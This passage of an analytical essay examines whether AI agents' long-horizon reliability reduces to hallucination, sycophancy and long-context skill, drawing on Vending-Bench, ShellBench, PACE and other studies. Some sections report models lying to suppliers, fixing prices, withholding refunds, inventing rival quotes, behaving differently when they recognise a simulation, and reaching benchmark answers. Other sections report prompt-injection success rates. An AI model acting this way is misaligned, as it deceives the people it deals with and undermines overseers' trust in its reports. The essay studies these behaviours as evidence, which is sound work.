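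This can explain only part of the gap. Opus 4.8 at High effort used roughly as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 at Max, but ended with $5,787 against $10,937. Lowering the effort closed about $2,800 of the roughly $7,900 gap, or about a third.

Token charges may be a simpler explanation for even that third. If the charge of $100 per million tokens covers reasoning, 28 million extra tokens would cost $2,800, the whole difference between the two settings. A typical run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, so an extra 28 million is plausible. The agent would then have been poorer at Max because of its larger token bill, even if compaction had erased nothing important. Excluding each run's token charges from the comparison would show how much of the difference remains.

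Chance could also explain the differences, since each balance averages only five runs. If individual runs typically differ from a model's average by half of that average, the gap between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at High effort, about $2,200, would be no larger than its standard error. Opus 4.8's improvement from Max to High would be about 1.9 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The gap between the two models at Max would be about three standard errors, which chance would be unlikely to produce. The scams and poor bargaining in the records make chance even less likely.

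If compaction did cause part of the loss, that is weaker evidence for the reduction claim than it may seem, because GraphWalks measures how well a model uses information that is still in its context. The agent's context was limited to 69,000 tokens, so it could not benefit from the model's improvement at 256,000 or a million tokens. A model's long-context score can therefore improve while an agent using it forgets more. This fits the separate-property claim, but the mismatch is partly due to the harness and might disappear with a larger context limit.

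The effect does not seem to be general either, since Andon Labs found that Fable 5 scored within the same low range at every reasoning effort. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 at only one setting would have made Opus 4.8 look either somewhat worse or far worse, depending on the setting.

### The training that Anthropic removed

The system card attributes the worse result to weak robustness to adversarial agents. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents. It later found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out for Opus 4.8. The company says this made the new model more susceptible to scammers and worse at negotiating with other agents.

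This explanation is the most convincing because it accounts for the two most expensive failures in Andon Labs' records and comes from Anthropic, the only organisation that knows how both models were trained. But Opus 4.8 differed from Opus 4.7 in many other ways, and Anthropic does not report testing this by training two otherwise identical models with and without the business exercises. The explanation also accounts for the empty machine and the messy notes less well than for the scams, although general business training might have covered restocking.

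If the explanation is right, it counts against the reduction claim as it applies to hallucination, sycophancy and long context, since those three weaknesses did not get worse and a fourth made the balance fall. Long-horizon reliability still might not be a separate property, because a short test could measure how well a model spots fraudulent offers. A researcher could show each model a few hundred supplier emails, some of them fraudulent, and count how often it agrees to pay the fraudulent ones. If Opus 4.8 fell for many more scams than Opus 4.7 in single emails, a broader version of the reduction claim would still hold. The length of the task would matter in its own right if the two models differed only after months of simulated trading.

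Some short tests of prompt injection did hint at trouble with Opus 4.8. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message so that an agent will obey them. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 with reasoning on and without extra safeguards. Single attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.0% of attempts in coding and 7.1% in computer use, compared with 2.3% and 0.5% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 did better in a web browser, where 31.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 40.0% for Opus 4.7, but testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7.

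This is weak evidence of a link, because the system card contains dozens of scores and someone who already knows that the balance fell can find one that fell with it. The two situations also differ. A prompt injection gives the agent an order from someone with no right to give one, while a dishonest wholesaler makes an offer that the agent is free to accept. Failures in both may share a cause, such as too much trust in incoming text, but only a comparison across many models could establish that.

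Other long tasks suggest that length was not the main problem. FrontierSWE gives agents up to 20 hours for each of 17 large engineering problems, such as building a database server. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 ranked first on the average result of five attempts, ahead of Opus 4.7 in third place, and was the most consistent model. A general loss of coherence over long periods should have shown up there. In programming, unlike in the vending business, nobody is trying to cheat the agent, and failing tests expose many of its errors.

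Toolathlon is a set of 108 office, shopping and research tasks that take about 20 turns each. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 59.9% of attempts, up slightly from 59.3%. But its consistency, measured as the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts (pass^3), fell from 52.8% to 48.1%. The drop is only five tasks, from 57 to 52, so it may well be noise.

### Whether honesty cost money

Opus 4.8 may also have earned less because it behaved better. The benchmark's instructions to every model emphasised profit, and its score does not subtract anything for lies or unpaid refunds. Claude World describes Opus 4.6 winning a 40% price cut by lying to a supplier. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6 beat its rivals while coordinating prices and avoiding refunds. Apart from some price-fixing, Andon Labs found no instance of Opus 4.8 using the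 deception or power-seeking of earlier models such as Opus 4.6.

Some types of misconduct could raise profits more than others. Price-fixing requires competitors, so it cannot have raised the single-agent balances. Refunds appear too small to matter much. TechRepublic reports that across six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. The difference is a little over $100 per run, and GPT-5.6 Sol still won. Lies about competing offers could be worth far more, because the cost of stock affects every sale and, apart from the scams, Opus 4.8's main disadvantage was in bargaining.

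Still, a model doesn't have to lie to get a good result, since it can evidently bargain well by collecting real quotes, and lying doesn't guarantee one. Andon Labs caught Fable 5 telling a supplier about a cheaper rival quote that did not exist, yet Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every setting. In the Arena, Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which never agreed to fix prices. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) cites a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that GPT-5.5 had also beaten Opus 4.7 there with honest tactics. Altman has an obvious interest in describing the win that way, but Andon Labs' posts confirm that GPT-5.5 won.

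Anthropic's account of the training is another reason for caution. If the same exercises taught Opus 4.7 both to trade well and to lie, removing them would make the next model more honest and lower its earnings, even if honesty itself did not reduce them. Comparing Opus 4.7 with 4.8 therefore can't show how much of the drop came from honesty and how much from lost commercial skill. A cleaner test would be to explicitly forbid Opus 4.7 to lie to suppliers or withhold refunds, and then measure how far its balance fell.

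To the extent that honesty lowered the score, the case is weaker evidence against the reduction claim. The claim is about how reliably agents do what their owners want, and few owners want a business that defrauds its customers, so a benchmark that rewards fraud can give a better agent a lower score. But avoiding misconduct does not explain why Opus 4.8 paid scammers or left the machine empty.

Opus 4.8 improved on honesty in both the short tests and the simulation, but the results for Opus 5 conflicted. In late July 2026, according to TechFeed, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published Arena results in which Opus 5 had invented rival quotes and broken 11 agreements with other agents, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. An honesty score therefore does not reliably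 predict even how honestly a model behaves in a long commercial task.

### When the agent knows that the shop is not real

Models often recognise the simulation, which affects their behaviour. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to fix prices because the simulation might punish it, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had given ethical reasons. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because the customers were simulated. It also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but proposed it later in the same run.

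Awareness of being in a simulation is a poor explanation for Opus 4.8's lower balance. A model that detects that its suppliers are imaginary has more reason to lie to them, which would tend to raise its score. It might also stop trying, but Opus 4.8 used five times the usual number of reasoning tokens, which suggests it did not. Awareness also had not increased dramatically. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Opus 4.8 distinguished real work sessions from synthetic copies with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

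Test awareness matters more for what any of these scores can predict, because a model may recognise the honesty tests as well as the vending simulation. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Opus 4.8 produces when it suspects a test, and the model's behaviour changed only modestly. That makes it less likely that the honesty gains appear only because the model thinks it is being tested, but it doesn't show how the model would run a real business.

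The wording of the task may matter as much as awareness. When Andon Labs ran the Arena with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, the instructions said that only the most profitable agents would keep operating and the others would be shut down, according to the profile *Andon Labs*. An ordinary shop owner would not give instructions like these. TechFeed reports that Petersson, replying to those who dismiss the misconduct as play-acting, said people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can tell a benchmark from a real business.

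## Two years of agent accuracy and reliability

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are only one generation apart. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy, the share of tasks an agent solves, rose steadily, but reliability improved only slightly. The newest models in the final version of the paper are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to the accompanying website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team had not yet had a chance to test Opus 4.8.

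This is some of the broadest evidence for the separate-property claim, because it suggests that the changes that make new models better don't automatically make them more reliable. But the study has no scores for hallucination, sycophancy or long context, so it can't test the reduction claim directly.

### Twelve metrics in four groups

Rabanser and colleagues studied how fields such as aviation and nuclear power assess their systems, and arrived at twelve metrics in four groups.

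| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action and take them in the same order; how much cost and time vary |
| Robustness | How far accuracy falls when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration); whether confidence is higher on solved tasks than on failed ones (discrimination); a score that combines both |
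| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how serious the violations are |

The agents worked on two benchmarks. The first was a set of 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. The researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

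Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tool calls fail 20% of the time, and changed formats, for example from 24-hour to 12-hour times. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model checked the record for rule violations.

If an agent solves a task in a share *p* of its attempts, its outcome consistency on that task is

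$$C = (2p - 1)^2.$$

The formula gives 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five attempts give 0.36. The first version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so figures from the early preprint are not comparable with those in the final paper.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

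### Reliability lagged behind accuracy

Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of actions in τ-bench makes consistent behaviour easier, although the benchmarks differ in other ways. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

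Across the 15 agents on the tracker's overall leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The two correlate at 0.92. More accurate agents nearly always had higher reliability scores, though the differences in reliability were small.

The correlation is mostly due to predictability, which correlates with accuracy at 0.93, partly because of how predictability is calculated. If an agent reports 90% confidence on every task, its predictability score rises from 0.35 to 0.83 as its accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. Robustness had little room to improve, since even the least accurate agent scored 0.92. Consistency correlates with accuracy at only 0.54, with a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.82. Of the three parts of the overall score, consistency therefore provides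 the best evidence that reliability is separate from general capability.

Even so, outcome consistency would be a poor measure for testing the reduction claim, because an agent can score high on it by failing every time. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, almost as high as the most accurate one at 0.85, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55. An agent that goes from always failing a task to sometimes solving it has improved, but its consistency score falls.

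Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 tasks on τ-bench, so each task is worth almost 4 percentage points of accuracy and small gains are hard to detect. They used one harness for each benchmark and warn that others could give quite different results. They also found that GAIA agents could reach the answers, either in a file on their own system or on websites that host the benchmark. Looking up answers makes an agent appear both accurate and consistent. The team closed these routes for the final version.

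### Better calibration without better discrimination

Newer models are better calibrated, especially Anthropic's. But on GAIA they are no better than older models at identifying which tasks they have failed, and some are worse.

An agent can score well on calibration but poorly on discrimination because calibration measures only whether confidence matches accuracy on average. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which tasks it failed. The discrimination score is based on every possible pair of one solved and one failed task, and is the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the solved one. Random confidence ratings would score about 0.5. The most accurate agent on the tracker's leaderboard scored 0.80 for calibration but only 0.54 for discrimination.

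Discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its likely successes from its likely failures, has generally improved on τ-bench, possibly because the agent can judge its progress from the simulated customer's replies. The practical gain is still small. An agent with this ability should be more accurate when it skips the tasks it is least sure of, but skipping them improved accuracy even modestly for only two of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

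Hallucination scores could improve in much the same way as calibration if a model declined more questions across the board. A shop owner needs an agent with good discrimination, because if it can identify the three doubtful orders out of fifty, the owner doesn't have to check them all. A hallucination benchmark that rewards general caution may therefore be a poor measure of how well an agent spots its own failures.

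### What repeated attempts show

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant that four people can reach, afford and eat at, using a folder of 180 files, some of which contain outdated information. *ShellBench* ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. It left out one combination of model and harness, for a total of 53,100 runs.

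OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average. It solved 62.5% of tasks on a single attempt (pass@1), 75.1% at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and 48.8% in all three (pass^3). If it had a 62.5% chance on every task, pass@3 and pass^3 would instead be

$$1 - (1 - 0.625)^3 \approx 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.625^3 \approx 0.24.$$

| Result of three attempts | If every task had a 62.5% chance | GPT-6 Astra |
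|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 24% | 48.8% |
| Mixed | 70% | 26.3% |
| All fail | 5% | 24.9% |

All three attempts had the same result about three-quarters of the time, and on most tasks the agent nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Based on these figures, another attempt at the same task would succeed about 86% of the time after a success and 23% of the time after a failure. METR's results for GPT-5 showed a similar split.

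This pattern is hard to explain if every step of every task carries the same small risk of error. It doesn't rule out the reduction claim, though, because a component weakness can also produce the same failure every time. Across all the models, 522 of 531 attempts at the restaurant task ended with the right place chosen, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because the models didn't name the files behind the decision, which the user had asked them to do. A task counts as solved only if the agent meets every criterion, so one repeated error can make an otherwise capable agent fail every time. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria for naming sources and handling outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 rose from 62.5% to 74.7%.

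Some of the mixed results may come from the grading. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. It agreed with human graders on 89.9% of the individual criteria sampled, but repeated grading gave six of 40 unchanged submissions both a pass and a fail. Such errors make an agent look less consistent than it is.

Across the 12 models, pass@1 and pass^3 correlate at 0.98, so pass^3 hardly changes the ranking when models differ widely in ability. It is more useful for comparing models of similar accuracy. Meta's Muse Wonder Full solved 47.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 26.0% on all three attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47.0% and 29.4%. A hundred tasks may be too few to confirm the 3.4-point difference in pass^3.

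### How new software can pass for a new model

In ShellBench, the choice of harness accounts for a larger share of the variation in scores when the models are closer in ability. Across the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation and the harness for 0.4%. The remaining 4.0% came from noise and from models responding differently to the same harness. These models range from very weak to very strong, which reduces the harness's share. Among the five best models, the model accounted for 65.6% and the harness for 16.5%. Successive frontier models are usually close in ability, so comparing them resembles the comparison among the top five.

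Two versions of Muse Wonder show how misleading this can be. The scores below are pass@1 in two harnesses, the open-source Pi and Anthropic's Claude Code.

| | Pi | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56.0% | 38.1% |

Muse Wonder Full scores almost 15 points higher than the earlier version in Pi but about 4 points lower in Claude Code. The lower score may be due to a technical mismatch between the model and Claude Code, since 18.9% of its runs there left no files at all, compared with none in Pi. Testing both versions only in Claude Code could therefore make it look as if the model had lost ability.

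The choice of harness can affect an agent's reliability even more than its accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 was 64.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of about 9 points. Its pass^3 was 54.7% in Codex and 37.7% in Claude Code, a difference of 17 points. Reasoning effort can matter as much as the harness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% of attempts at its lowest setting and 48.9% at its highest.

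Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, which had the highest average of the five harnesses. But OpenClaw led Pi by only 0.01 points, and it fell to fourth when the researchers removed the criteria on sources and outdated information.

Published scores for Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 differ by up to 8.1 points, nearly as much as the 8.5 points that Opus 4.8 gained over Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's system card. The system card reports 74.6% for Opus 4.8. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists 78.9% from OpenAI's comparison and 82.7% from Anthropic's tests with a harness called mini-SWE-agent. Differences in effort or computing resources may have contributed to the gap.

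The gap is even larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based environments whose rules the agent must work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests and uses compaction in long sessions. If better memory explains the gain, a new harness can help an agent retain more earlier information without changing the model's long-context score.

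This is a strong argument for disclosing the harness with every agent score. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 leaderboard does this, listing GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.4% in Codex and Claude Fable 5 at 33.8% in Claude Code, so readers can see that both the model and the harness differ. Its comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, which scored 21.1%, is cleaner because both ran in Claude Code. The harness's name alone is not enough because developers constantly update their software, so ShellBench also gives the exact version of each harness and the effort settings.

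### How success falls with length

Unlike ShellBench and the Princeton study, *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) varies task length systematically. Khanal, Tao and Zhou wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long they would take a person. They tested ten open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, in 23,392 runs. The last three columns of the table show the average share of each task that agents completed, weighted by the importance of its parts.

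| Human time | Pass@1 | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Every model did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but the decline depended heavily on the type of work. Scores in software engineering fell by half, while those in document processing hardly changed. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. The number of steps an agent takes may therefore matter more than the time a person would need.

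They also argue that success fell faster than independent errors would predict. For example, Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If the 30-minute to two-hour tasks took four times as many steps, it should have solved about 33% of them, but it solved only 22.2%. The result depends on that assumption. If the longer tasks took eight times as many steps, the prediction would be 11%, and the model would have exceeded it.

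The ranking of the models changed somewhat with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on short tasks (94.9%) but came fourth on the longest (66.7%). Three models close behind it on short tasks still succeeded on about 80% or more of the longest. Even so, success rates on the shortest and longest tasks have a correlation of 0.91 across the ten models. General capability alone could explain this correlation, since the models differ so much in size.

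Khanal and colleagues also divided the variance of results on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. The ratio was about 2.5 for the best models and below 1 for the weakest, and they interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability. Most of this difference follows from the models' success rates alone. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. The variance therefore grows by a factor of 2.5 when a model's success rate falls from 94% to 83%, which is closer to one half, and shrinks when the rate falls from 18% to 5%.

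A tool that let the agents save notes and added those notes to every later prompt did not improve results on the longer tasks for any of the ten models, and it made results worse for some. Opus 4.8 had similar trouble with its many overlapping notes, so adding memory to a harness does not always make up for a weakness in the model.

### The measure to use

The best agent-side measure for testing the reduction claim is pass^k at several task lengths, with the same harness and effort setting for every model. Unlike outcome consistency, it doesn't reward an agent for failing every time, and unlike the overall reliability score, it doesn't include the agent's confidence ratings. Because pass^k correlates so closely with general capability, researchers should also compare models with similar pass@1.

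Reporting pass@k alongside pass^k would help show which kind of failure changed. The gap between the two is the share of tasks that an agent solves in some runs but not others, which is 26.3% for GPT-6 Astra. If an agent invents facts only occasionally, a model that hallucinates less should let it solve some of these tasks every time, so pass^k would rise more than pass@k. If the agent makes the same error in every run, the gain should come from tasks it always failed before, and both measures would rise.

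Neither measure shows whether an agent noticed and corrected a mistake along the way, an ability central to the separate-property claim. The Princeton metrics do not measure it directly either, because their fault tests involve broken tools, not the agent's own errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends also assessing recoverability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, and examining the whole course of a task, not only its result.

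Runs on most of these benchmarks are also much shorter than the tasks in dispute. The median ShellBench run took between 1.3 and 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness. The Princeton researchers stopped agents after 10 minutes on GAIA and 5 minutes on τ-bench. Khanal and colleagues limited each run to 120,000 tokens of input, even on tasks that would take a person hours. An average ShellBench run in Claude Code produced 10,800 tokens. A simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 typically takes 60 to 100 million tokens, several thousand times as many.

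Vending-Bench 2 has no pass mark, but researchers could set a minimum balance in advance and count a model as reliable only if all five of its runs exceed it. Four profitable runs can keep the average balance high even if the business fails in the fifth.

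## Predicting agent scores from short tests

Short tests can predict agent scores fairly well, so developers can get a rough idea of a new model's score in minutes instead of days. But these predictions provide little support for the reduction claim, because a short test can predict an agent's score without measuring anything that causes the agent to fail.

### One hundred questions in place of an agent benchmark

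*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores of 14 models on four agent benchmarks and on 44,238 items from 19 ordinary benchmarks. The agent benchmarks were GAIA, SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs in software), SWE-bench Multimodal (the same kind of work with screenshots and diagrams) and SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose bugs). A full run of SWE-bench Verified cost about $600 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while most of the ordinary items cost less than two cents each.

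For each agent benchmark, PACE selects 100 ordinary items in two ways. The first takes the items whose scores best match the models' ranking on the agent benchmark. The second also uses how much each item contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of scores, which favours items that separate the models in the same way as many others do. A linear regression on each group predicts a model's agent score from its item scores, and PACE takes a weighted average of the two predictions.

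Song and colleagues tested the method with leave-one-out prediction. They set aside one of the 14 models, selected the items and fitted the regressions using the other 13, and then predicted the agent score of the model they had set aside. They repeated this for every model. This test is essential when there are so many more items than models. Even if every score were random, more than 300 of the 44,238 items would correlate with the agent score at 0.7 or more, positive or negative, across 13 models, and these chance correlations would not help predict a new model's score. Lasso, a standard type of regression that selects its own items, came within 0.5 percentage points on average for the models used to fit it, but missed by 5.7 points on the models set aside.

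PACE's predictions for those models were better:

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation with actual scores | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

The small errors are weaker evidence that PACE works than they seem, because even a nearly useless method will have small errors when models score similarly. On SWE-bench Verified, the models' scores were so close that Lasso's predictions were off by only 2.8 points on average, even though their correlation with the actual scores was just 0.16. The rankings are better evidence, since guessing would put only half of the pairs in the right order.

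Leave-one-out prediction is also easier than predicting a new generation of models. Of the 14 models, 11 had at least one other model from the same developer in the set. When Song and colleagues set aside Claude Opus 4.6, for example, they could still use Opus 4.5. A harder test would leave out all of a developer's models, or use older models to predict newer ones. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a new model has a different architecture or training method. They also tested only one harness and gave no error bars for the main results.

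### What the selected questions measure

PACE predicts agent scores without directly measuring hallucination or sycophancy, since none of the 19 ordinary benchmarks tests either. These weaknesses could still cause many of the agents' failures. If models that hallucinate less also tend to do better on puzzles, the puzzle scores will already contain much of the information that a hallucination test would add.

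Test items can predict an agent's score well without resembling its work. SWE-bench Verified contains only text, but 63 of the 100 items selected to predict scores on it came from two tests of visual reasoning and web pages. Song and colleagues suggest that these items separate the leading models especially well, while most of the models can already handle the items on planning and writing code. A skill that an agent needs on every task can therefore be a poor predictor, because the models hardly differ in it.

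The results for long context are mixed. Song and colleagues list it among the skills that all four agent benchmarks require. Of the items selected to predict SWE-bench Multimodal scores, 38 test long context, but the items selected for SWT-Bench all test planning or visual understanding instead. The 38 items may have been selected because SWE-bench Multimodal requires agents to combine information from across a project, but 14 models are too few to rule out that other items would have predicted the scores equally well.

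Much of PACE's success may come from the general capability factor. With only 25 items, its average error across the four benchmarks was 4.0 points, barely more than the 3.8 points with 100 items, as we would expect if the items mostly measured one broad ability. Song and colleagues also conclude that PACE mainly captures how the models rank by capability. They did not compare it with a prediction from a single capability index, which would have shown how much the careful choice of items added.

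### Small tasks designed to predict large ones

In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), Brown, Du Toit and colleagues first proposed abilities that an agent might need for long tasks, including persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and then wrote programs that generate simple tasks to test them. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, the benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. Three other tests correlated with SWE-bench at more than 0.8. One test that took only about ten steps correlated strongly with many tests that took hundreds.

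The uncertainty in the 0.95 correlation depends on how many models were tested. With five models, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.42 to almost 1, and with ten, from about 0.80 to 0.99. The 0.95 is also likely to be partly luck, because it is the highest of several correlations. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars, and they recommend testing more models on more of these small tasks.

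Adaptability is more relevant to the separate-property claim than factual recall is, since an agent that adapts well should recover better from its mistakes. If the result held up in a larger study, it would suggest that a short test can measure at least part of what long tasks require. But four different tests correlated strongly with SWE-bench, and general capability would also produce those correlations.

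### Six models, predicted one at a time

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested whether specific abilities help predict if a run will leave a shop's records in the correct state, when the prediction already includes a general score. Six models, including Claude Haiku and two versions of DeepSeek V4, handled 16 retail tasks from τ²-bench under seven versions of a harness, in 1,547 runs.

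The basic prediction used each model's score on a short benchmark and three measures of how complicated the task was. A second version added the model's scores on separate short tests of planning, tool coordination and failure detection. In each round, the prediction was fitted on five models and applied to the sixth, a procedure called leave-one-model-out prediction. None of the sixth model's runs were used in the fitting, so the prediction could not benefit from earlier data on how that model behaves.

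Adding the three extra tests barely improved the predictions. R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for, rose from 0.152 to 0.154. The predictions ranked a successful run above a failed one 74.4% of the time, up from 73.4%. Both R² values are low partly because chance strongly affects individual runs, so they are not comparable with results for averages over many runs.

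At face value, this is evidence against incremental validity, but six models are too few to rule it out. In each round, the regression estimates five numbers from five models (a constant, a weight for the benchmark and a weight for each of the three extra tests). After allowing for differences between tasks, it can match all five models' average success rates exactly, even if the extra tests are irrelevant, so its weights are a poor basis for predicting the sixth model. One unusual model can also change the result a lot. Claude Haiku, for example, had a perfect score on the short benchmark but never succeeded with the basic harness, although the study includes relatively few of its runs.

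Another result from the study shows why 1,547 runs cannot make up for having only six models. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's failure-detection score was related to how much it benefited from a final check of its work. A conventional calculation gave a *p*-value of 0.00007, normally very strong evidence. When they instead estimated the uncertainty by leaving out each model in turn, the *p*-value was 0.54, which is no evidence of a relationship.

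Of the extra tests, only the planning test was clearly reliable. Almost every model scored nearly perfectly on tool coordination, and even when the researchers added harder items, the six models averaged between 92% and 100% on them. The reliability of the failure-detection scores was very uncertain. So the study is only weak evidence that specific abilities do not matter, and it did not test hallucination, sycophancy or long context.

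### Benchmark scores and gains from longer runs

These studies predict a single final result, but an agent that works for hours can also improve its solution along the way. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks in ten categories, such as formal proofs and system optimisation. Some tasks gave agents 12 hours. The researchers recorded each agent's best score so far at several points during a run.

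One study summarised 29 published benchmark scores for each model as five components, and used these to describe how well the model starts and how quickly it improves. It fitted curves of score over time to the first 60% of the time on one group of tasks and the first eight hours on the other, then forecast the remaining scores. The forecasts had an average R² of 0.844.

These forecasts are weaker evidence that benchmark scores predict long runs than they seem, because the researchers had already seen the same models' early scores when they forecast the later ones. An early score is a good guide to a later one even without any benchmark. The fairest way to judge what the benchmarks add is to compare different forecasts of the same later scores.

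| Basis of the forecast | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Assume that the last early score does not change | 3.10 |
| A separate curve for each model, with no benchmark scores | 2.52 |
| One benchmark component | 4.86 |
| Five benchmark components | 2.31 |
| Nineteen benchmark components | 2.49 |

The five components reduced the error by only 0.2 points compared with separate curves. Even this may overstate the benefit, because Zheng and colleagues chose five partly based on the later scores. When they chose the number using only the early scores, they got 19, and the advantage almost disappeared.

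Five components may do better than one only because each category included just four or five models. With one component, each model's curve has to follow from a single number, but five components leave enough freedom to fit each model almost separately, using the benchmark scores mostly to tell the models apart. The poor result with one component therefore may not show that specific skills matter beyond general capability.

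On average, benchmark scores correlated at 0.45 with a model's final score but at only 0.19 with how often it was still improving near the end of a run. If late improvement requires persistence or learning from feedback, this gap supports the separate-property claim, since the benchmarks would be missing those abilities. The gap appeared in seven of the ten categories, but it shrank to 0.09 when the researchers left out one model.

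A model can also stop improving because it has already found a good solution. In system optimisation, three models made at least 91% of their measured gains in the first 60% of their budget, while GLM 5.2 made only 71.5%. Models in this category with higher scores on AA-LCR, a long-context benchmark, and SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, gained earlier and improved less often at the end. Measuring only late improvement could therefore make good use of long context look harmful. Scores on graduate science questions and broad knowledge showed the same pattern, so it probably reflects general capability rather than long-context skill or factual recall specifically. With only four models in the category, the pattern could also be chance.

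### Why a good forecast can have the wrong explanation

Forecasting one score from another requires only a stable relationship between them, while the reduction claim requires that one weakness cause another failure. Without that causal link, a forecast can fail when developers change how they train models. Suppose a developer has always improved its models at visual puzzles and bug fixing together. Puzzle scores will predict bug-fixing scores very well. If the developer then trains the next model only on puzzles, the predicted bug-fixing score will rise, but the actual score will stay the same.

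Claude Opus 4.8 may be a real example. Its capability scores would have led us to expect a higher balance than Opus 4.7's in the simulated vending business, but those scores did not reflect Anthropic's removal of business training.

A developer could also train on the predictive questions themselves, so Song and colleagues recommend refreshing PACE's questions or keeping them private.

A failed prediction doesn't refute the reduction claim either. If all the models in a study were equally sycophantic, sycophancy could cause many of their failures without explaining why some models failed more than others.

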